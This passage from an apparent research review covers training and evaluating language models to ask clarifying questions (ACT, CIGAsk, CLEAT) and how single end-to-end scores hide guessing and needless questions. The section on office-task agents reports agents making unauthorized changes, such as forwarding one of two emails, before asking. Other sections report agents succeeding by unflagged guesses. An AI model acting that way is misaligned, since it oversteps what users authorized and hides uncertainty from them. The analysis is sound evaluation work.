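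A combination of these causes is plausible. Suppose that 16% of the examples contain a question and that the model hasn't yet learned to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones. It would then give asking a probability of about 16% for every request. If it always chose the more likely action, it would never ask.

This guess would also explain how Li and colleagues could later train the model to ask. Their next stage rewards questions that the model produces by random sampling, so the model must have asked at least occasionally. However, the explanation holds only if they tested the fine-tuned model without random sampling. They say their evaluations use the most likely output, but they also mention sampling for conversations with several turns. Counting the questions in the 1,300 conversations, and training on those conversations for longer, would show whether the guess is right.

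More data doesn't always help either. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about reading passages, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Zephyr had a macro F1 of 44.6 after training on 50 conversations, 52.6 after 100 and 45.1 after 250. The scores imply that after 250 conversations it asked on about 46% of ambiguous turns and 42% of clear ones, so it had learned to ask but barely distinguished between the two. Noisy labels may be one reason. Another may be that ambiguity takes a less regular form in Abg-CoQA than in PACIFIC, where a question often lacks a year or category that the model can look for in a table.

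### Preference pairs that differ in action

Chen and colleagues' own method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), shows the model a good reply and a bad one that takes the other action. For the cream request, the good reply is the gold question and the bad reply might be "4,228". Gemini Ultra writes the initial bad replies.

During training, the model also writes a reply of its own to each request:

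1. If the reply takes the wrong action, it replaces the bad reply in the pair.
2. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until there is a final answer.
3. If that answer is good enough, the whole conversation replaces the good reply. Otherwise, it replaces the bad one.

The model then learns from the pair through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes one reply more probable relative to another:

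Loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good) ÷ π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) ÷ π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability that it gave the same reply before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one.

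The third step lets ACT train the answer as well as the decision. Suppose the model asks the gold question but then swaps the two figures in its answer. The good example is the gold question alone, and the bad example is the same question followed by the wrong answer. The question's probability cancels out, so the loss lowers only the probability of the swapped figures. Chen and colleagues' algorithm works this way, but their main text uses only the model's first reply as the bad example, which would not train the answer.

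These are the results on PACIFIC, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Conversations | Macro F1: fine-tuning | Macro F1: ACT | Final-answer F1: fine-tuning | Final-answer F1: ACT | Post-clarification F1: fine-tuning | Post-clarification F1: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.9 | 43.5 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 57.4 |
| 250 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

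With 50 conversations, ACT improved the decision by 13 points and the final answers by less than one point. With 250 conversations, its lead in macro F1 shrank to under 3 points. Chen and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to start catching up when there is much more data, and Su and Healey's results are consistent with this. Their fine-tuned Qwen made 104 wrong decisions on PACIFIC's validation set, while ACT made about 103 with 250 conversations. The models and the ways of counting turns differ, so the similar totals are only suggestive evidence.

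Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of ACT mattered, using 50 conversations. Training on pairs that contrasted different actions, but included none of the model's own replies, gave a macro F1 of 74.8. Adding the model's own replies, without simulating the rest of the conversation, raised it to 81.4. Adding the simulation raised macro F1 by only 0.8 but post-clarification F1 by 7.1, which suggests that it mostly helped the model use the user's replies. When the pairs contrasted a stronger model's reply with a weaker one's, regardless of action, macro F1 was 59.4, below ordinary fine-tuning.

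These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the best version of each ACT model using pairs from the validation set and report the PACIFIC results on that same set.

### One reward for when to ask and one for how

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, starts from the fine-tuned model that never asks. The model makes five attempts at each request, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Every attempt's reward includes the F1 score of its final answer, and two further rewards cover the decision whether to ask and the question itself.

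The first depends on the gold label:

| | The model asks | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous turn | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Unambiguous turn | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so the difference within each row matters more than the values themselves. Asking earns 0.6 more than answering on an ambiguous turn and 0.3 less on a clear one. A missed question therefore loses twice as much reward as a needless one. To maximize this reward alone, the model should ask whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. GRPO also divides by the spread of the five rewards, which weakens the two-to-one ratio.

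The second reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the gold answer with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed:

Information gain = log P(gold answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(gold answer | conversation without it)

In the operating loss carryforward example, suppose the frozen copy assigns the answer 73,260 a probability of 20% without the user's reply and 80% with the reply "as of December 31, 2019". The gain is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, which Li and colleagues multiply by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.42. If a vague question only makes the user repeat the request, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. They limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, so the reward for a single question is at most 0.6.

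This reward depends on the simulated user not revealing the answer. If the user gave the figure, the probability of the gold answer would rise sharply and the model would learn to ask for the answer. The ban on numbers in the simulated user's prompt helps prevent this.

Freezing the copy also seems to help. When Li and colleagues let the model under training estimate the probabilities, the standard changed as the model learned. Ask recall was 23.3%, compared with 87.3% with the frozen copy, and answer F1 was 0.607, compared with 0.795.

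With the frozen copy, the reward stage raised the 7B model's F1 from 0.581 to 0.795. A 3B model reached 0.673 and asked on 53.9% of ambiguous turns and 17.9% of clear ones. Of the two extra rewards, removing the label-based one mainly reduced asking, while removing information gain mainly made the answers worse.

The results are sensitive to the size of the first reward. Ask recall rose from 68.1% at a value of 0.1 to 87.3% at 0.3, then fell to 78.9% at 0.5, although a larger reward should encourage more questions on ambiguous turns. F1 was about 0.70 at both 0.1 and 0.5. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance could explain part of the peak at 0.3. But a separate run at 0.3 with a different simulated user reached an F1 of 0.783, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance.

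Reward training takes far more computing than supervised fine-tuning. For the 7B model, Li and colleagues needed about 22 hours on eight H100 processors for the reward stage and 1.5 hours for the fine-tuning before it.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

CIGAsk still relies on a gold label for each turn. *CLEAT*, from October 2026, replaces the label with a measurement of whether asking helps the model in its current state. From the same point in a conversation, and with the same hidden user goal, the model continues several times. In some runs it first gets the reply to a particular question, and in others it carries on as it likes:

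Value of a question = average result after asking it − average result when carrying on

If both runs with the question succeed but only one of the two without it does, the question's value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the model can't use the reply, the value is zero because both averages are the same. The value is also zero if the model would have asked the same thing anyway, since it can still ask when it carries on.

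With only two runs each way, a single measurement is very rough. If the model succeeds half the time either way, the measured difference in success rate has a standard error of 0.5. A small additional model, the controller, therefore learns from many such comparisons to predict the value of asking about a detail. In use, the controller takes a list of up to six missing details and asks about the one with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The main model trains on the same runs, and new runs update the values as it improves.

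The researchers didn't test CLEAT on PACIFIC. They used Qwen3-4B on other benchmarks, including IN3's vague and clear tasks and AskBench's incomplete requests:

| Training | Right decision on IN3 | Correct answers on AskBench | Obtained every missing detail on AskBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 38.7% | 24.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5% | 43.9% | 25.7% |
| ACT, adapted | 66.1% | 45.3% | 26.5% |
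| CLEAT | 84.0% | 48.4% | 34.9% |

Fine-tuning improved the decision by 12 points but hardly changed how often the model obtained every detail. The decision was also the easier part to learn on PACIFIC. The comparison puts ACT at an unfair disadvantage because the researchers trained it on a fixed set of pairs, without new replies generated by the model during training. Including those replies made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' tests.

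CLEAT's questions also have fixed wording, because its controller inserts the chosen detail into the template "Could you tell me: …?". Its results therefore concern which detail to ask about and what to do with the reply, and don't show that a model has learned to phrase a good question.

### Asking too much on unfamiliar questions

A model trained to look for missing years might start to ask for clarification too often. Li and colleagues checked this with 500 questions from each of two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ Open, which they had not used in training. Their 7B model asked on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of those from NQ Open. When they made it answer directly, it did slightly better than the original Qwen on both datasets, so the training had not damaged its general knowledge.

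The low rates suggest that the model won't constantly interrupt users, but they don't show that it asks at the right times. NQ Open draws on the same Google searches as AmbigQA, whose annotators found that many of the questions had several possible answers. A rate of 9.4% could therefore mean that the model asks too little. Some of its questions were useful. For example, when someone wanted to know who won an Oscar "this month", it asked for the year. Another question only asked whether the user meant a gangster due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939, without offering an alternative.

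Other reward schemes have produced more needless questions. *When and What to Ask* trained one model on requests with missing details and another on requests with false claims. Before the last turn, any final answer was penalized 2 points, while a question about a missing detail or false claim earned 0.8 or 1 point, so answering immediately was never the best move in training. On IN3's clear tasks, the share of direct answers fell from 100% to 62.5% for the first model and 50% for the second.

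Those percentages probably rest on very few tasks. Every direct-answer rate the paper reports for IN3 is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight clear tasks and that the models answered five and four of them directly. The difference is still in the direction the rewards would lead one to expect. CLEAT also asked needless questions on IN3. It was right less often overall than on the vague tasks alone, so it must have asked on more than 16% of the clear ones.

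*When and What to Ask* reports that ordinary fine-tuning improved its model's questions but lowered the model's scores on subjects outside the fine-tuning data, especially on HealthBench, a test of health conversations.

Different training labels may help. Kim and colleagues took the questions a model had got wrong and had it rewrite each one to be more specific. They labelled the original question ambiguous if the rewrite's wording was much more predictable to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of questions labelled ambiguous and questions it had already handled correctly.

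After training on 1,382 such examples, Mistral 7B scored an F1 of 83.5 on ambiguous questions in AmbigTriviaQA, a dataset not used in its training. It scored 76.4 when trained on 10,036 human-labeled examples, and 67.8 when trained on a random 1,382 of those. But the first two versions were nearly tied, at 41.8 and 41.3, on questions whose answer depends on a place. Kim and colleagues' method also changed which clear questions were used for training, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

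## What a single end-to-end score hides

Training can change a model's decisions about whether to ask and its final answers by very different amounts, but comparisons between models often use a single end-to-end score. Such a score, like the average F1 of the final answers or the share of tasks completed, measures only how a conversation or task ends.

### Different policies with similar scores

Li and colleagues retrained their 7B PACIFIC model without one or both of its extra rewards, one for asking at the right time and one for asking useful questions. The last column follows from their published rates:

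| Extra rewards in training | Final-answer F1 | Ask recall | False-ask rate | Post-clarification F1 | Conversations with a question, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 | 358 |
| Useful questions only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 | 58 |
| Timing only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 | 262 |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 | 43 |

Two models were each trained with one extra reward, one for timing and the other for useful questions. Their final-answer F1 scores differ by only 0.008, which could easily be chance. But the model with the timing reward missed about one in four ambiguous turns, while the other missed about five in six.

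The scores are close partly because only 16% of PACIFIC's turns are ambiguous. Even if the model without the timing reward scored zero on every ambiguous turn it missed, that would lower its overall score by only 0.13. The models' strengths also cancel out. The model with the timing reward averaged about 0.76 when it answered directly and 0.70 after a question, while the model without it averaged about 0.74 and 0.73.

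One of these models has to ask far more often, while the other has to ask better questions and fewer needless ones. Removing the timing reward also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed, mostly because the model wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request instead of asking.

A larger model can also make up for a worse policy. The 3B model trained with both rewards asked on 53.9% of ambiguous turns and scored 0.673. The 7B model trained without either reward asked on only 8.7% but scored 0.683, presumably because it was better at reading tables.

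Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, found a similar match in a shopping game. A user mentions an item, such as a jacket, and the model can name the item or ask about something like its brand or price. Of the 2,483 test requests, 782 could refer to more than one item. They tried several prompts with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Prompted behavior | Accuracy | Questions per request | Ambiguous requests with no question | Clear requests with a question | Reward |
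|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 79.2% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.584 |
| Act as a shopping assistant | 78.2% | 0.79 | 73.9% | 51.9% | 0.486 |
| Ask only when unsure | 84.5% | 0.44 | 40.2% | 0% | 0.646 |
| Always ask, then continue until sure | 88.1% | 1.29 | 0% | 100% | 0.633 |

The ordinary shopping assistant was almost as accurate as a model that never asks. Most of its questions were offers, such as whether to add the item to the cart, and these rarely helped it find out which item the user meant. They also didn't lower its accuracy on clear requests, because those came with only one item to choose from.

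The reward does count the questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1:

Average reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × questions per request

This puts the shopping assistant well below the model that never asks. But the last two policies get nearly the same reward, although one never asks a needless question and the other asks one on every clear request. Their order also depends on the penalty for asking: if it were less than about 0.085 per question, always asking would get the higher reward.

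Two equal totals can come from successes on different tasks. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that watch video from a user's point of view and shop or save videos on a website. Qwen3.5-27B completed 83 of 200 tasks when it got the whole video beforehand and 82 when the video arrived during the task. In the second setting, it failed 27 tasks it had completed in the first and completed 26 it had failed. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each task ran once per setting. In another comparison in the paper, where everything ran three times, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 24 of 92 task versions.

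### Better decisions, worse answers

A change that makes an assistant better at deciding whether to ask or answer can make its final answers worse. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, ten example conversations in its prompt, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The decision score below is macro F1, except on AmbigSQL, where it is action accuracy. The final-answer scores use a different measure for each dataset.

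| Dataset | Decision: standard | Decision: step by step | Final answers: standard | Final answers: step by step | After a question: standard | After a question: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | 81.4 | 85.1 | 58.7 | 52.8 | 49.7 | 32.8 |
| Abg-CoQA | 46.5 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 62.0 | – | – |
| AmbigSQL | 72.1 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 70.3 | 75.2 | 72.2 |

Step-by-step prompting improved the model's decisions about whether to ask or answer on all three datasets, but its final answers got worse on two of them. Someone who saw only the final-answer scores for PACIFIC might conclude that the prompt had made everything worse, and would miss the improvement in choosing when to ask.

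With step-by-step prompting, the score on PACIFIC fell from 49.7 to 32.8. Part of that fall may come from a change in which conversations count, as with the prompt that spelled out the two actions. The published scores imply about 235 justified and 72 needless questions with step-by-step prompting, far more than with the standard prompt. But the score for all final answers also fell, and the average for direct answers seems to have dropped by two or three points. That average should have risen, if anything, because fewer of the direct answers were guesses on ambiguous turns.

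The examples in the prompt may explain this. The "reasoning" in each is a single sentence stating whether the user's question is ambiguous, followed immediately by the reply. This focuses the model on whether to ask or answer, but doesn't show it how to find the right cells or work through a sum. Including reasoning about the calculation might have improved both the decision and the answers.

On AmbigSQL, the model's success rate after asking fell by three points, but its overall result improved. If the model guessed right on only about 30% of ambiguous requests, as two other Gemini models did, asking instead of guessing would more than double its chance of success, easily outweighing the drop.

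### Lucky guesses

A model that guesses 4,228 for cream is right whenever the user happens to mean 2019. In the shopping game, the model that always answered at once got 1,967 requests right, but 266 of those were ambiguous requests on which it could only guess. Lucky guesses made up about 14% of its correct answers.

Testing every reading of a request limits this kind of luck. In one Abg-CoQA conversation, the user asks what materialism contrasts with. The answer is idealism if the user means the two main categories of philosophy, but idealism, neutral monism and spiritualism if the user means explanations of reality. Chen and colleagues run such a request once for each reading, with a simulated user who has that reading in mind. A model that asks can be right every time. A model that always gives the same answer can be fully right only once, so its average over *n* readings is at most:

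Average score for a guess = 1 ÷ *n*

When a question has two readings, a model that guesses one still earns half the credit. It may earn more on Abg-CoQA, where the scorer measures similarity in meaning and "idealism" overlaps with the longer answer. A stricter scorer could give credit only when the model is right under every reading, so a guess would earn nothing. That might be too harsh if nearly all users mean the same thing. Weighting each reading by how often people mean it would be fairer, but few datasets include those frequencies.

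*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also tests every annotated reading of its AmbigQA questions. When a model asks for clarification of a clear question, the simulated user repeats the original question, so asking needlessly doesn't directly reduce accuracy. The paper therefore sets a required level of precision for clarifying questions and reports accuracy alongside precision and the share of requests on which the model asks.

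*EgoUseBench* shows that many of an agent's successes can be guesses. In 28 of its tasks, the user's words could refer to several things in view. The agent can ask, and its first question gets a prepared reply that resolves the ambiguity, but the scorer checks only the final state of the website. GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model from October 2026, succeeded on 23 of the 28 tasks and asked a question on only one.

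The researchers then read what the agent had seen and done before each success. In 20 of the 23 cases, Terra made its choice while at least two possible targets still required different items. Across four models, this was true of 69 of 78 successes. If Terra's 20 such successes didn't count, its overall success rate on the benchmark's 200 main tasks would fall from 87.0% to 77.0%.

Terra's guesses were probably not random. With two equally likely targets, random guessing would work about half the time, and Terra did much better than that. It may have picked the most prominent object, which is often what a person means. But when the request spelled out the target, Terra completed all 28 tasks, so guessing may still have caused five of its failures.

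The six main models asked only three questions in 168 runs of these tasks, and all three runs with a question succeeded. They asked more questions in a set of longer tasks that also included new requests or changes in the scene. Gemini 3.8 Flash got a clarifying reply in 26 of 68 such cases, and DeepSeek in nine.

Guessing is easy to overlook when a task can continue without the missing detail. In *Ambig-DS*, data-science agents often chose a default when the request left out how to measure success, because their code would run anyway. A prompt that encouraged questions made them ask more even when nothing was missing, so they asked more often but were not much better at noticing missing details.

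### Changes made before asking

A wrong guess matters more when an agent acts on it, because a user can ignore a wrong figure on the screen but can't unsend an email. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, 45 of them ambiguous, involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one ambiguous task, the user wants the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject.

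The prompt included an instruction to ask when a request was ambiguous. Even so, in 192 of the 495 runs on ambiguous tasks (38.8%), the agent changed something before asking, for example by forwarding one of the emails.

The paper's success score doesn't show whether a model makes changes before asking, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal to check and every run on them counts as a success. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had nearly equal success rates, 88.1% and 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made changes before asking on 26.7% of ambiguous tasks and DeepSeek on 62.2%.

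The automatic successes also inflate one of the paper's main findings, that 12.8% of successful runs (252 of 1,972) included an unauthorized change. Of those 252 runs, 192 were on ambiguous tasks. On clear tasks, where success was not automatic, the figure was 4.1% (60 of 1,477), which is still a real problem.

Counting only changes made before asking would favor an agent that always asks. Gemini 3.1 Pro made such changes least often, on 20.0% of ambiguous tasks, but it also had the highest rate of apparently needless questions on clear tasks, 17.3%. Gemini 3 Flash made changes before asking on 40.0% of ambiguous tasks, but its rate of apparently needless questions on clear tasks was only 2.6%.

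A success score can make a safety measure look purely harmful. On a selection of 115 tasks, a prompt that made GPT-5.4 seek confirmation before risky changes reduced the share of runs with unauthorized changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its success rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Without the automatic successes, the drop was larger, from 65 to 46 of the 70 clear tasks. The test doesn't simulate a reply, so an agent that stops to confirm a good plan fails the task, even though a real user could simply approve the plan.

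### Trusting the decision score alone

It would be just as misleading to report only how well a model chooses between asking and answering. These are Chen and colleagues' results on AmbigSQL for Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning, with Gemini 1.5 Pro for comparison:

| Model | Conversations | Action accuracy | Correct final queries | Correct queries after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 50 | 77.4% | 21.9% | 13.9% |
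| Zephyr | 100 | 97.2% | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| Zephyr | 250 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Zephyr | 14,000 | 99.8% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step by step | 10, in the prompt | 79.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |

After training on 250 conversations, Zephyr took the wrong action on about four of the 2,068 test requests but ended with a wrong query on about 1,013. Its success rate was about 51% both overall and on clear requests, so its main weakness was writing database queries, whether or not it had asked a question first.

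The decision score was also too close to its maximum to show progress. It stayed at 99.8% after training on all 14,000 conversations, while the share of correct queries rose by 12 points. The score ranks the models in the wrong order for most users, who would get more correct results from Gemini even though Gemini took the wrong action about a fifth of the time.

AmbigSQL may make the decision to ask unusually easy, because a fine-tuned model could partly learn to recognize the three kinds of rewriting behind its ambiguous requests. The shopping game has a similar shortcut, because a clear request comes with only one item in the list. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that 150 training examples were enough for an F1 of 0.973 on this decision, but the model named the right item only 33% of the time on a sample of requests that needed at least two questions. With 29,635 examples, it reached 88%.

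A model can also learn to ask questions without getting anything useful from the replies, and its ask rate alone won't show this. When Li and colleagues trained their 3B model without the reward for useful questions, it asked about as often as the version with that reward, but its post-clarification F1 fell to nearly zero.

### What end-to-end scores get right

For someone choosing an assistant, the final result is still the most important thing to measure. It depends on every step, so measuring it can reveal problems that tests of separate steps miss. Ta and colleagues point out that many earlier benchmarks checked only whether a model detected ambiguity and wrote a plausible question. Such a test can't show whether the model uses the reply or stops asking when it should.

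An end-to-end score also needs no ambiguity labels. The evaluator has to know what the user meant and what the right answer is, but doesn't have to decide whether the request called for a question, which is often debatable. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, human reviewers reached a clear majority on 13 of the tasks labeled ambiguous, and agreed that 10 of those 13 needed clarification. Li and colleagues also warn that labels reflect the annotators' judgment, so a model trained on them may work less well for people who phrase their requests differently.

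Scoring the result can also credit good replies that don't fit the labels, such as giving the cream figures for both years at once.

A model can even learn when to ask from outcomes alone. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a small add-on model to choose between a question and an answer, using only the reward for the final answer minus a penalty for asking questions. It learned to ask on nearly every ambiguous request and almost no clear ones. This is encouraging, although a model fine-tuned on the ideal moves wrote the candidate questions and answers.

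These are good reasons to keep the end-to-end score as the main result, provided it covers the different readings of a request and comes with enough detail to explain it.

### What to report together

Most of these figures can come from the same test conversations:

| Figure | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Final success on all requests, tested under every plausible reading | Wrong results for users, whatever the cause |
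| The same score for a model that always answers | Little or no benefit from asking |
| Ask recall | Guesses on ambiguous requests, including lucky ones |
| False-ask rate and questions per conversation | Needless questions, or too many for the benefit |
| Share of questions that got the missing detail | Questions about the wrong thing |
| Conditional final accuracy for ambiguous and clear turns separately, with counts | Wrong answers after the right action |
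| For agents, how often they change something before asking | Harm that a success score can miss |
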